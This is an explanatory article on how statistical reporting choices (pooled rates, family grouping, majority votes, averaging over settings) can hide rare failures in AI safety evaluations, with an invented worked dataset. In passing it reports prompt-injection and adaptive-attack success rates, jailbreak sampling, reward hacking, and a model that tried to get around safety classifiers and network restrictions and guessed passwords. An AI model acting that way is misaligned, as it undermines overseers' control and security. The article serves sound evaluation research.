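# Statistical reporting choices that erase tail failures in safety evaluations

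## Test items, families, repeated runs and rare failures

In a safety evaluation, evaluators give an AI system prompts or tasks that could draw out forbidden behaviour and count the failures. Developers publish the results, usually as percentages, in system cards, the technical reports that accompany a new model. For example, Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results on single messages about suicide and self-harm that posed a potential risk. Fable 5.1 gave a harmless answer 99.30% of the time (± 0.34%) when testers reached it through the developer interface. That figure covers all the languages in the test, so it would be the same whether the other 0.70% was spread evenly across them or almost wholly in one.

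To turn individual test runs into a published percentage, evaluators choose which runs to count, which to merge or drop, what to average over, and how to express uncertainty. Many of these choices are routine in other kinds of measurement, but in a safety evaluation they can remove the most serious results, because rare failures are often concentrated in a few groups of related test cases.

### What a safety evaluation records

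An *item* is one test prompt or, for an agent (a system that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line), one task. Items usually belong to a *family*, a group of items that come from one source. For example, evaluators often rephrase one dangerous request, translate it or put it in a story, or they plant many different attacks in the mailbox of one simulated office. *HarnessSafe* (2026), a benchmark for the software that surrounds agents, sorts its 328 cases into families and computes an attack success rate for each family. Ordinary capability tests have a similar structure. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of model testing, describes reading tests that ask several questions about one passage.

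Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same item can pass on one run and fail on the next. Evaluators therefore run each item several times, and each run is called a *rollout*. A *random seed* is a number that fixes the random choices in a run. Reusing it with the same settings should reproduce those choices, but in practice it does so only roughly. The *temperature* sets how much randomness enters the choice of words. At temperature zero the model always takes its most probable next word, so the seed should make no difference. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four models on 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures, with five seeds at each. At temperature zero, between 5% and 12% of prompts, depending on the model, still changed their safety label from one seed to another. Larsen attributes this to small differences in the arithmetic of graphics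 chips and to inconsistency in the model that assigned the labels.

In this literature, "seed" can also mean a starting text. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, calls a starter set of 18 test items a "seed benchmark", which has nothing to do with random numbers. *Source prompt* is a clearer name for a text from which evaluators derive a family of items. A random seed usually labels a single pass through every item in the test, so a column headed "results by seed" could give results for each family or for each pass.

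Each rollout then gets a yes-or-no score for whether it contains a *boundary violation*, an output or action that breaks a rule the system must never break, such as sending private files to a stranger. A *tail failure* is a violation that is rare over the whole test but may be frequent in one small part of it. In Larsen's data, for example, Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models, complied outright in 5.9% of its responses, but Larsen gives a compliance rate of 45.9% for the 112 prompts about copyrighted material. Larsen sorted the prompts into topics afterwards, by keyword, so the grouping is rough. Reproducing copyrighted text is not the most serious harm in the set, but a worse behaviour with the same distribution would be just as hard to see in the average.

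Rollouts from one family tend to come out alike, since they share whatever made the system fail or hold firm. Four terms from survey statistics describe the consequences:

- The *intra-cluster correlation* measures how alike the results within a family are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).
- The *design effect* is the factor by which this clustering multiplies the variance of a mean.
- The *effective sample size* is the number of independent rollouts that would carry as much information about the mean as the clustered ones do.
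- A *clustered standard error* is a standard error, the usual measure of a mean's uncertainty, that allows for correlation within families.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses Hurlbert's term "pseudoreplication" for the mistake of treating repeated runs of one item as independent observations.

Two more measures treat the repeated runs of an item as a set. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k do. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security benchmark for agents, uses pass^k to study reliability over repeated trials. The difference matters for safety, where "success" means keeping the rule, because a system that keeps it only once in ten runs can still have a high pass@10.

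### Scale, repetition and attackers

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from a mismatch of size. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They give each query i an elicitation probability p_i, the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The chance of at least one bad answer when n queries each run once, which they call the aggregate risk, is then

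$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

Every additional query with a probability above zero pushes this towards 1. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, work a simple case: a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, produce one harmful output a day on average. (The chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%. Their footnote treats the two quantities as equal, which is nearly true only when the expected number is well below one.)

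Failures in real use can be too rare for a test of normal size to detect reliably. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had a new OpenAI model write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations, then compared its rate of misbehaviour with the rate they later found in actual traffic. Their largest miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (behaviour that earns reward in training by an unintended shortcut). They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2. A test of 1,000 rollouts sampled from the same traffic would contain 0.35 cases on average, so most such tests would contain none, and a count of zero would not rule out a rate this high. ChatGPT has more than 1 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*. If each of them held one conversation a week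 and the rate applied to all, there would be roughly 350,000 cases every week. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the measured traffic covered only the company's "Thinking" models and users who let OpenAI use their data.

Repeating a single prompt can also reveal failures that one answer misses. Angell and colleagues gave five small safety-trained models 313 plainly harmful requests, without any jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's safety training). They first took one answer per request, always choosing the most probable next word, and then sampled 10,000 random answers per request. In the first test, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both gave harmful answers to 1.6% of requests. Over 10,000 samples, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of requests and Qwen to 63.9%. Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, went from 0.3% to 17.9%.

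These larger figures depend heavily on the accuracy of the automatic judge that labelled the answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would, through those errors alone, record a "harmful" answer for about 63% of requests. Olmo's much lower figure is some evidence that the judge's error rate was lower than that, at least on Olmo's style of answer. The finding that sampling one answer per request misses many failures is better supported than the exact percentages.

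Attackers look for the rare failures that ordinary users encounter by accident, and they can try repeatedly. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports tests of prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. On a benchmark of 28 scenarios, an attacker with one attempt succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with up to 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. If each attempt on Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, an attacker with 15 attempts would have succeeded about 38% of the time. The lower observed rate suggests that successes are concentrated on certain targets, with some failing repeatedly and others resisting every attempt.

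Two more results from the same card show the bunching. An adaptive attacker, one that refines its attacks in response to what a model does, made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios and each of 14 scenarios in which the model operates a graphical desktop. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking and no additional safeguards, the attacker succeeded in 0.56% of the coding attempts and 0.54% of the desktop attempts. The coding successes were spread across 13 of the 40 scenarios, but the desktop successes all came from one of the 14. Since 0.54% of 2,800 attempts is 15, the attacker succeeded in about 7.5% of its attempts on that one scenario, fourteen times the average. People outside Anthropic can work this out only because the company published the scenario count as well as the attempt count.

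The 7.5% rate comes from a test that Anthropic describes as deliberately permissive, because the attacker could optimise against the very scenarios in the test, and real attackers usually cannot. More generally, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) points out that a search for failures shows where and how a model fails, but not how likely it is to fail under any independently chosen distribution of prompts. A rate from an adversarial test is therefore a poor guide to how often the model will fail in everyday use. It does bear on what a determined person could achieve, and for that purpose even small rates matter. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it wrote that a 1% attack success rate against its browser agent "still represents meaningful risk". A single success may be enough if the violation is irreversible, such as the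 destruction of data or a payment to a thief.

### An invented evaluation with twelve violations

The invented dataset below is small enough to check by hand. It has 40 families of 5 items each, and the evaluator runs every item with the same 5 random seeds, for a total of 40 × 5 × 5 = 1,000 rollouts. Twelve of them are boundary violations. In the table, "V" marks a violation and a dash marks a safe rollout. Rows that cover several items contain only dashes because none of those items failed on any seed.

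| Items | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Violations / rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | V | V | V | V | V | 5 / 5 |
| A2 | V | V | – | V | – | 3 / 5 |
| A3 | – | – | – | V | – | 1 / 5 |
| A4, A5 | – | – | – | – | – | 0 / 10 |
| B1 | – | V | – | V | – | 2 / 5 |
| B2 to B5 | – | – | – | – | – | 0 / 20 |
| C1 | – | – | – | V | – | 1 / 5 |
| C2 to C5 | – | – | – | – | – | 0 / 20 |
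| The other 37 families (185 items) | – | – | – | – | – | 0 / 925 |
| **All 40 families** | | | | | | **12 / 1,000** |

Family A has nine of the twelve violations, family B two and family C one. Item A1 fails in every run. Item C1 fails in one of five runs, and an evaluator who stopped after three runs would have recorded it as safe.

An evaluator could publish any of three correct summaries of this table, which measure different things. The *pooled rate* is all violations divided by all rollouts, ignoring families, which here is 12 out of 1,000, or 1.2%. It is the chance that a rollout picked at random from this test is a violation. The attack success rate in *DUMA-Bench* (successful attacks divided by total attempts) and Anthropic's percentage of attempts are both pooled rates.

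The *any-violation rate* is the share of families in which at least one rollout violated the boundary. Here it is 3 out of 40, or 7.5%, at 25 rollouts per family. It measures how widely the weakness is spread across the situations in the test. Anthropic's count of scenarios with at least one successful attack is a published example. The rate has to be reported with the number of rollouts, because more rollouts of the same families can raise it but never lower it.

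The *worst-family rate* is the highest violation rate in any single family. Family A has 5 items, each run with 5 seeds, and 9 of the 25 rollouts are violations, a rate of 36%. That is thirty times the pooled rate, and it is the relevant rate for a user whose ordinary work resembles family A or an attacker who knows to target it.

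## Fixing the claim, the unit and the families before the run

The pooled rate of 1.2%, the any-violation rate of 7.5% and the worst-family rate of 36% all come from the same twelve violations. An evaluator who picks one of them after the run can therefore choose how safe the system looks. To prevent this, the evaluator makes three decisions in writing before the first rollout:

1. State the claim that the evaluation has to support.
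2. Name the unit that the claim concerns: a rollout, an item, a family or a whole attack campaign.
3. Write the rule that assigns each item to a family.

### The claim

An evaluator making a claim about boundary violations usually states how often they happen on average, that no family in the test had one, or that the rate is below some bound. In the invented evaluation, the second claim is false because three families had violations. The pooled rate is below 2%, but to claim that bound the evaluator would also need a confidence interval whose upper end is below 2%. If the bound applies to each family separately, family A's rate is 18 times the bound.

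*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), a study of how language models handle reworded questions, distinguishes similar claims about ability. It recommends measures such as the share of questions a model gets right in every wording, its average accuracy across wordings, and the share it gets right in at least one wording. If a safe rollout counts as a right answer, the families in the invented evaluation score 92.5%, 98.8% and 100% on these measures. The last figure is useless for safety because, like pass@k, it ignores all the failures in a family that has at least one success.

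The right claim depends on the decision it will inform. The average is enough to estimate the harm from mistakes the operator can easily reverse, but a claim about every family is more useful when a violation is irreversible. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers trials that compare people working with and without AI, recommends choosing a single primary outcome in advance and matching it to the deployment decision. It also allows a composite of several outcomes if researchers justify the weights beforehand. The same advice suits safety tests, where researchers can report the other rates as secondary results.

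Showing that a new model is safer than the old one takes a much larger test than certifying a single model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,679 independent prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. That is roughly twelve times as many as Kaur requires to certify one model against a 1% rate.

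### The unit

The rollout is the natural unit for a claim about what users receive, because a user who asks once gets the result of one run. The item fits a claim about requests, such as the share that lead to at least one violation in five tries. The family fits a claim that is meant to hold in situations outside the test.

*GYROval* cites a result by Abadie and colleagues that whether to cluster depends on how researchers sampled their units and assigned treatments, not only on whether results within a group are alike. An evaluator who picks 40 scenarios to represent the thousands an agent will meet has a sample of 40, however many rollouts each scenario gets. If the claim covers only those 40 scenarios, the evaluator is not generalising to other families, so the remaining uncertainty comes from the randomness of the rollouts.

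Everything inside the chosen unit then counts as one observation. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of social bias in language models, made 54 versions of each prompt and drew 25 answers to each version. Its significance test moves each prompt's 1,350 answers as a single block.

Attack campaigns are easy to miscount because each one contains many attempts. Suppose an expert sends a model a hundred probes and studies each reply before writing the next. Kaur counts this as one trial, since the probes are neither independent nor drawn from the same distribution. A second trial begins only when someone reruns the whole procedure from the start, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. An evaluator who counts probes instead multiplies the sample size by the length of the campaign. Kaur considers this the most likely way for evaluators to misapply the method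 in their own favour.

By this rule, the 2,800 attempts on desktop tasks in Anthropic's July 2026 system card count as at most 14 trials, one per scenario, for a claim about desktop tasks in general. The success rate per attempt is still a fair measure of how much effort the attack took.

One campaign can nevertheless be strong evidence. Kaur imagines a procedure that succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If it fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Suppose instead that an evaluator uses a fixed set of prompts, which elicits harmful output from an unsafe model once in 1,000 prompts and from an acceptable model half as often. The evaluator would need about 4,400 harmless results in a row to lower the odds as much. Kaur chose these rates for illustration, and measuring them for a real procedure is difficult.

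### The Claude 2 model card

The model card for Claude 2, which Anthropic released in July 2023, is an early example of a result whose unit is hard to determine. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version*, Anthropic tested the model on 328 harmful prompts, including some common jailbreaks from the internet. In four cases the model gave a response scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. But as Kaur points out, Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so the test included 328 × 5 = 1,640 responses.

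Readers can calculate the rate per prompt, which is 4 out of 328, or 1.2%. Kaur gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. That interval treats the prompts as independent, so it is probably too narrow if many of them shared a jailbreak.

The rate per response cannot be calculated because the card does not give the number of harmful responses. If a prompt counted among the four whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, the total would be between 4 and 20 out of 1,640, or 0.24% to 1.22%. Under a different rule, such as averaging the five scores, the total could fall outside that range, because prompts that passed might also have produced harmful responses. The card reports that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses, which Kaur calls intra-cluster correlation described in words.

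Kaur argues that a deployment claim needs the rate per response, since responses are what users receive. This is right for people who ask once, but the rate per prompt is more relevant to someone who resends a jailbreak until it works, as long as the report states that the rate covers five tries. Neither rate measures failures by family. If the four prompts were one jailbreak template wrapped around four requests, that template would account for every failure, and 1.2% would greatly understate how well it works.

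The card is history now, and Anthropic's July 2026 card avoids the problem for its adaptive attacks by giving both counts.

### Rules for assigning items to families

Evaluators can group items in several ways, and each has a characteristic weakness.

| Rule | What one family contains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Source prompt | All rewordings, translations and framings of one starting text | Two authors may have written the same request separately |
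| Template | All items with the same jailbreak wording, whatever the request | One dangerous request is scattered over many families |
| Scenario | All tasks or attacks in one simulated setting | One setting can contain unrelated weaknesses |
| Harm concept | All items about one kind of harm | The boundaries are a matter of judgement and are easily too broad |
| Embedding similarity | Items whose embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) lie close together | The cut-off is arbitrary, and shared vocabulary can hide different intentions |

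The source prompt is a sensible default unit of counting when a program has generated many variants of a few texts. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an extreme case from an attempt to build a classifier that sorts patients' written complaints in Kinyarwanda by urgency. A program wrapped each source sentence in different greetings, time expressions and closing lines. One sentence about a fever and a rash became 446 rows, all with the same urgency label. The evaluation set has 17,942 rows but only nine source sentences, one of which accounts for half the rows. The project's acceptance check counts source sentences and requires 710 to assess overall accuracy. It therefore produced no results for 38 subgroups of the data and reported no metric at all.

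Even nine is too high a count, because some of the sentences express the same complaint and the nine form only five groups. Bayizere compares two versions of the fever complaint, one spoken by the patient and one by a relative. The two share no opening characters, and their word overlap is 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, well below the 0.85 at which the project's check flags near-duplicates. Only the authors' own record links them. Bayizere measured word and character overlap, so comparing embeddings might have caught this pair.

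Matching finished items to their sources also caused errors. The program removed a sentence's final full stop before adding a time expression, so the finished item no longer matched its source, and the software assigned some items to a shorter phrase that began the same way. Evaluators can avoid both problems by storing the family label when they write each item.

Bayizere limits the argument to wrappers that add no information. If a wrapper changes the syntax, tone or content, counting only the sources understates how much information the rows carry. Jailbreak templates often do this, since the wrapper itself may be what makes the model fail. Suppose 20 harmful requests are each placed in 10 templates, and a model always fails with one template and never with the others. Grouping by request gives 20 families that all have a violation, with a worst-family rate of 10%. If the items are grouped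 by template instead, only one family in 10 has a violation, and its 100% rate identifies that template as the cause. When items have two plausible parents like this, the evaluator should record both labels and name one grouping as primary.

The size of the families matters as much as the principle used to define them. The next table shows the invented evaluation under three rules. The last row assumes that families A, B and C fall under the same broad topic.

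| Rule | Families | Families with a violation | Worst-family rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each item is its own family | 200 | 5 (2.5%) | 100% (5 of 5 rollouts) |
| The original families | 40 | 3 (7.5%) | 36% (9 of 25) |
| Four broad topics of 50 items | 4 | 1 (25%) | 4.8% (12 of 250) |

The pooled rate is 1.2% in every row. The finest rule treats the related items in family A as separate evidence, which makes violations look less widespread and usually makes confidence intervals too narrow. Its worst-family rate also comes from only five rollouts. The coarsest rule dilutes family A with hundreds of safe rollouts and leaves very few units for estimating uncertainty. *GYROval* cites a customary minimum of about 50 clusters for the standard clustered methods, so even 40 families is slightly too few by that standard. It also reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to give false alarms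 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time.

A study can also end up with several rules for counting units. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) investigates why a model trained on bad advice in one narrow field starts to misbehave in others. In one experiment, Nadaf merged repeated copies of a prompt by their identifiers, which gave 75 units. In another, Nadaf used the identifiers from when the test was built, which gave 83. In a third, Nadaf removed some topics and grouped the remaining prompts by their text, which gave 52. These counts add up to 210, but the 83 are the same 75 prompts plus eight more, and the 52 are a subset of the 75, so the three experiments together used no more than 83 different prompts. Nadaf therefore reports no combined sample size.

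The choice of unit affects the rates as well. For one set of 700 answers, Nadaf finds a misalignment rate of 45.4% when averaging within each prompt first and 50.4% when counting every answer equally. Including answers close to the training topic raises the rate to 58.3%. The direction of the effect is the same under all three methods, but a reader who compared 45.4% from one report with 58.3% from another would see a difference that comes entirely from which answers were included and how they were averaged.

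### Writing the plan before the results

In another experiment, Nadaf prevented training from changing certain directions in a model's weights, then measured whether the model leaned less towards misaligned answers. The p-value was 0.033 with individual rows as the unit of analysis and 0.052 with prompts as the unit. Nadaf reports both, but a researcher who was free to choose the unit after seeing the results could have published only the one below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

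Grouping items into families allows the same freedom. An evaluator who has seen family A's 36% violation rate could merge it with three similar families that had no violations and report a worst-family rate of 9%. A critic could make item A1 its own family and report 100%. Either grouping might be defensible if chosen before the run.

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows why it is needed with 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a later estimate. The versions differed in details such as the model, the system prompt and the treatment of outliers. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none or the reverse.

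Vaccaro argues that preregistration is more necessary when experiments are quick and cheap to rerun, because researchers can try many versions and leave no trace of them. Vaccaro quotes and disagrees with Horton and colleagues, who doubt that preregistration is worth the trouble when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro's argument seems right for safety tests too, where a developer can rerun a whole evaluation overnight. A developer could still explore first and register only the version that came out well, so Vaccaro's template requires researchers to disclose their pilot runs. This makes deception riskier but cannot rule it out.

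Gringras (2026) calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, which is itself a large preregistered study. Six models answered the same test cases directly and through three kinds of scaffold (software that adds steps around a model). Gringras registered the hypotheses, scoring rules and main statistical model in advance, and listed 29 analytic choices that could have been made differently. Each case appears up to 24 times, once for each combination of model and setup, so the analysis clusters by case.

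Some items that Gringras had registered as a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) turned out to test factual knowledge about AI. Gringras kept them as a separate control, added a real sycophancy test in an addendum, and logged other deviations from the plan, including a change of statistical model. Readers can see what changed because they have the original plan.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting evaluations, sets an earlier deadline: a public, verifiable plan before developers build the test. The plan should state the scope, the intended claims and the criteria for selecting or excluding tasks. For the invented evaluation, the core of such a plan could be short:

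The primary claim is that no family has a boundary violation in its 25 rollouts. The unit is the family, which contains all items written from one source prompt or from source prompts that request the same act. The author records each item's family when writing the item. The test has 40 families of 5 items, and every item runs with the same 5 random seeds. The pooled rate and the worst-family rate are secondary results. Any grouping made after the run is exploratory.

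A full plan would also give the exact model version, the prompts, the scoring method and the rules for excluding runs.

Evaluators will still notice patterns they did not foresee. Suppose items A1, B1 and C1 all involve forwarding an email attachment, and together they have 8 violations in 15 rollouts, a rate of 53%. The evaluator should publish this rate next to the registered results and label it "exploratory". It is probably too high, because the evaluator found the group by looking at where the failures were. Readers should treat Larsen's copyright group with similar caution, because it was also formed after the run.

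The developer can start work on the eight violations at once without confirming them, but the general claim that the system mishandles attachments does need confirmation. Vaccaro recommends a separate preregistered study for findings of this kind. Here, that study would need perhaps 20 new requests to forward an attachment, because rerunning A1, B1 and C1 would only measure the same three items more precisely.

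## What mean scores and pooled accuracy leave out

After a run, the evaluator has one score for every rollout and usually begins by averaging them. Each step of the calculation discards information that nobody can recover from the percentage alone. Scoring a rollout 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise discards severity, because a minor breach and a disastrous one both count as 1. Adding the scores discards which families the violations were in. In the invented evaluation, the total would still be 12 if every violation were in a different family. Dividing by the number of rollouts discards the size of the test.

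### RadSaFE-200

Wrong answers to medical questions differ greatly in severity. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of this variation an average hides. Its test, RadSaFE-200, has 200 text-only multiple-choice questions about radiology. A radiologist marked the wrong options that could plausibly lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement if someone acted on them. A model that chooses one of these makes a "high-risk error". A second radiologist labelled all the options again without seeing the first labels.

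The researchers asked 34 models every question under six conditions, collecting 40,800 answers in total. In the "closed-book" condition, the models saw only the question and its options. In others, they also received material such as a clinician's explanation or passages from a radiology website.

Higher accuracy did not always come with fewer high-risk errors. When the models received passages from a single search, they averaged 76.0% accuracy and 9.6% high-risk errors. With a report from a multi-step search, accuracy rose to 78.1% and high-risk errors to 10.3%. The rate of risky errors that a model repeated consistently when asked again rose from 5.7% to 8.0%. These differences are small for a test of 200 questions, so a cautious reading is that the extra accuracy brought no gain in safety.

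The high-risk errors were also concentrated in a few questions. In the closed-book condition, the models averaged 73.5% accuracy and 12.0% high-risk errors, but on 15 questions more than half of the models made high-risk errors, with rates from 52.9% to 97.1%. Those questions were 7.5% of the total and accounted for 374 of roughly 816 high-risk errors, or about 46%. The average high-risk error rate on the other 185 questions was about 7%.

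Wind and colleagues chose the 15 questions after the run by ranking the results, but chance can hardly explain the pattern. If the errors had fallen at random, each question would have had about four, but even the last of the 15 had 18. A question that almost every model fails may also have a faulty answer key, and all 34 models failed the same two of the 15. Someone has to read the questions to tell a shared blind spot from a bad question, and a reader who sees only the 12.0% has no reason to do so.

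### Pooled and family-averaged rates

An evaluator who has sorted items into families can average in two ways. Let family *f* have *n_f* rollouts and a violation rate of *r_f*, and let there be *F* families and *N* rollouts in all. Then

$$\text{pooled rate}=\sum_f \frac{n_f}{N}\,r_f \qquad\qquad \text{family-averaged rate}=\frac{1}{F}\sum_f r_f$$

The pooled rate weights each family by its size, while the family-averaged rate weights all families equally. The two rates are identical when the families are equal in size, as in the invented evaluation, where every family has 25 rollouts and the average of 36%, 8%, 4% and 37 zeros is again 1.2%. If the sizes differ, the rates match only when size happens to be uncorrelated with the violation rate. The pooled rate is lower when the larger families tend to be safer.

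The number of queries in each family often reflects how researchers built the test. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four models on 538 plain Chinese queries about harmful subjects and 8,877 versions disguised in 21 ways, including as acrostics. The models gave unsafe answers to between 0.93% and 3.35% of the plain queries and between 11.68% and 30.05% of the disguised ones. Since 94% of the queries are disguised, the overall rates (11.06% to 28.43%) barely reflect performance on the plain ones. A model with the lowest rate in both groups would have a pooled rate of about 11.1%, but only 6.3% if the two groups counted equally. Neither figure estimates how often users would get unsafe answers, because the 94% depends on how many disguises the researchers applied, and none of the queries came from real conversations.

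An average can also hide a weak group when the other groups are large and safe. In its September 2026 card, Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 on a prompt-injection benchmark of 37 scenarios. The rate was 4.1% for tasks on a graphical desktop, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other uses of tools. Weighting the three kinds of task equally would give 1.5%. The relevant figure for someone who uses the model only to operate a desktop is 4.1%, which Anthropic reports beside the average.

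The choice of average can also change which of two models looks safer. Suppose an evaluator runs models X and Y through the same 900 easy rollouts and 100 hard ones, and treats each group as a family.

| Model | Violations, easy | Violations, hard | Pooled rate | Family-averaged rate | Worst-family rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 of 900 (0.1%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 2.1% | 10.1% | 20% |
| Y | 27 of 900 (3%) | 3 of 100 (3%) | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3% |

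X looks safer on the pooled failure rate, although it fails on 20% of the hard rollouts and Y fails on only 3% of them. The ranking depends on the share of hard rollouts. If 15% of the rollouts were hard instead of 10%, X's pooled failure rate would be 3.1% and Y would look safer.

Adding easy items also lowers the pooled rate without any change to the model. Suppose someone adds 4,000 rollouts of harmless requests to the invented evaluation, and none produces a violation. There are still twelve violations, but the pooled rate falls from 1.2% to 0.24%. If the new rollouts form one large family, the family-averaged rate falls only to 1.17%. If they form 160 families of 25, the family-averaged rate also falls to 0.24%, and the any-violation rate falls from 7.5% to 1.5%. The worst-family rate stays at 36% in both cases.

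A large denominator can have an honest purpose, such as measuring ordinary use. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes monitoring of the model's use inside the company. Opus 5 occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to access a service illegitimately. In one case, an early version guessed passwords after being accidentally logged out. These behaviors occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That rate is a fair measure of their overall frequency, but most completions presumably involved no such obstacle, so it doesn't show how often the model tries to get around an obstacle when it meets one.

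Even a breakdown by category can look reassuring when each prompt has only a few runs. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) includes a conventional summary by category, based on at most three runs per prompt, in which most categories showed few failures and the models looked much alike. The failures were highly concentrated in a small set of unstable prompts. Even for the model that failed more often, about two-thirds of the prompts produced no failures.

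### Averaging over settings

Developers sometimes also average results across the settings in which a model runs. Anthropic's July card reports how often several Claude models refused 112 harmful tasks that involved operating a computer. Opus 5 refused 93.75% of the time, Mythos 5 85.71%, Sonnet 5 84.68% and Opus 4.8 81.70%. According to a note under the table, the Opus and Sonnet rates are averages of results with and without thinking (written reasoning before the model acts), but the Mythos rates cover thinking only. The September card does the same.

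If the two settings count equally, Opus 5 must have refused at least 87.5% of the time in each, since neither rate can exceed 100%, so it did better than Mythos 5 whichever setting one compares. For Opus 4.8, the rate with thinking could be anything from 63.4% to 100%, so readers cannot tell from the table whether it did better or worse than Mythos 5 under the same conditions.

Averaging a model's results on a test with and without thinking can hide a large difference between the two, in either direction. In the July card's prompt-injection tests without additional safeguards, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of coding attempts with thinking and 17.44% without it. In a web browser, the rates were 31.5% with thinking and 17.8% without it.

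Reporting results separately also makes mistakes easier to trace. In September, Anthropic disclosed that Gray Swan, the security company that runs the coding attacks, had found an error in its earlier tests. Because a default setting had changed, some newer Claude models had run with thinking on in tests labelled "without thinking". If the July card had given only an average for those tests, readers could not have told which part of the average was wrong.

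A setting can even determine which model answers. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1 as a possible cyber risk, the older Opus 4.8 may answer instead. On one set of coding scenarios, attackers succeeded against this combination in 9.26% of attempts. But Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses, and attacks on it succeeded 9.77% of the time. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests, with no successful attacks. The pooled rate is right for the product, which includes the fallback, but it almost entirely measures Opus 4.8. The 369 requests aren't a fair test of Fable 5.1 either, because the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous attacks.

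### Majority votes over repeated runs

An evaluator who runs each item several times may keep only the majority result to smooth out randomness. In the invented evaluation, five items had at least one violation, but a majority vote over the five seeds records only A1, which failed five times, and A2, which failed three times, as unsafe. It records A3, B1 and C1 as safe despite their four violations, so families B and C appear to have no violations. With yes-or-no scores, the majority result is the same as the median, which ignores rare values much as a trimmed mean does.

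When each item is scored by the majority result across repeated runs, adding runs makes an occasional failure more likely to be observed but less likely to be reported. If an item fails 20% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one failure rises from 67% in five runs to 99.6% in 25, while the chance that failures form a majority falls from about 6% to less than 0.1%.

Voting is appropriate when the product itself generates several answers and returns the most common one. Wind and colleagues tested voting with eight models, most of which answered each question 20 times. In the closed-book condition, it raised accuracy from 79.3% to 80.0% and lowered high-risk errors from 9.4% to 9.1%. They also tried votes among three different models. On average, these groups made more high-risk errors than their best member, and on 5.9% of closed-book questions all three models chose the same wrong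 answer. Voting can correct errors that appear in only some of the answers, but most of the errors here recurred. It also can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting files.

### Comparing attack success rates

An attack success rate is also an average, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often compare rates that measure different things. They treat each published rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on the attacker's goals and resources, on what counts as success, and on how the researchers combine repeated attempts. They give two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison:

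- *Conceptual coherence* means that comparing the underlying probabilities would support the claim.
- *Measurement validity* means that each published rate accurately measures the probability it is supposed to measure.

Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B. GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request, had a success rate of 31%. Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings for sampling the model's words, had one of 89%. But the researchers in that study took one response per request for GCG and 392 for Generation Exploitation, then scored only the most promising of the 392. If each response had an independent 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 would be harmful about 98% of the time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, likewise notes that the attempt budget and stopping rule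 determine whether a rate describes single attempts, cumulative success or the time to first success.

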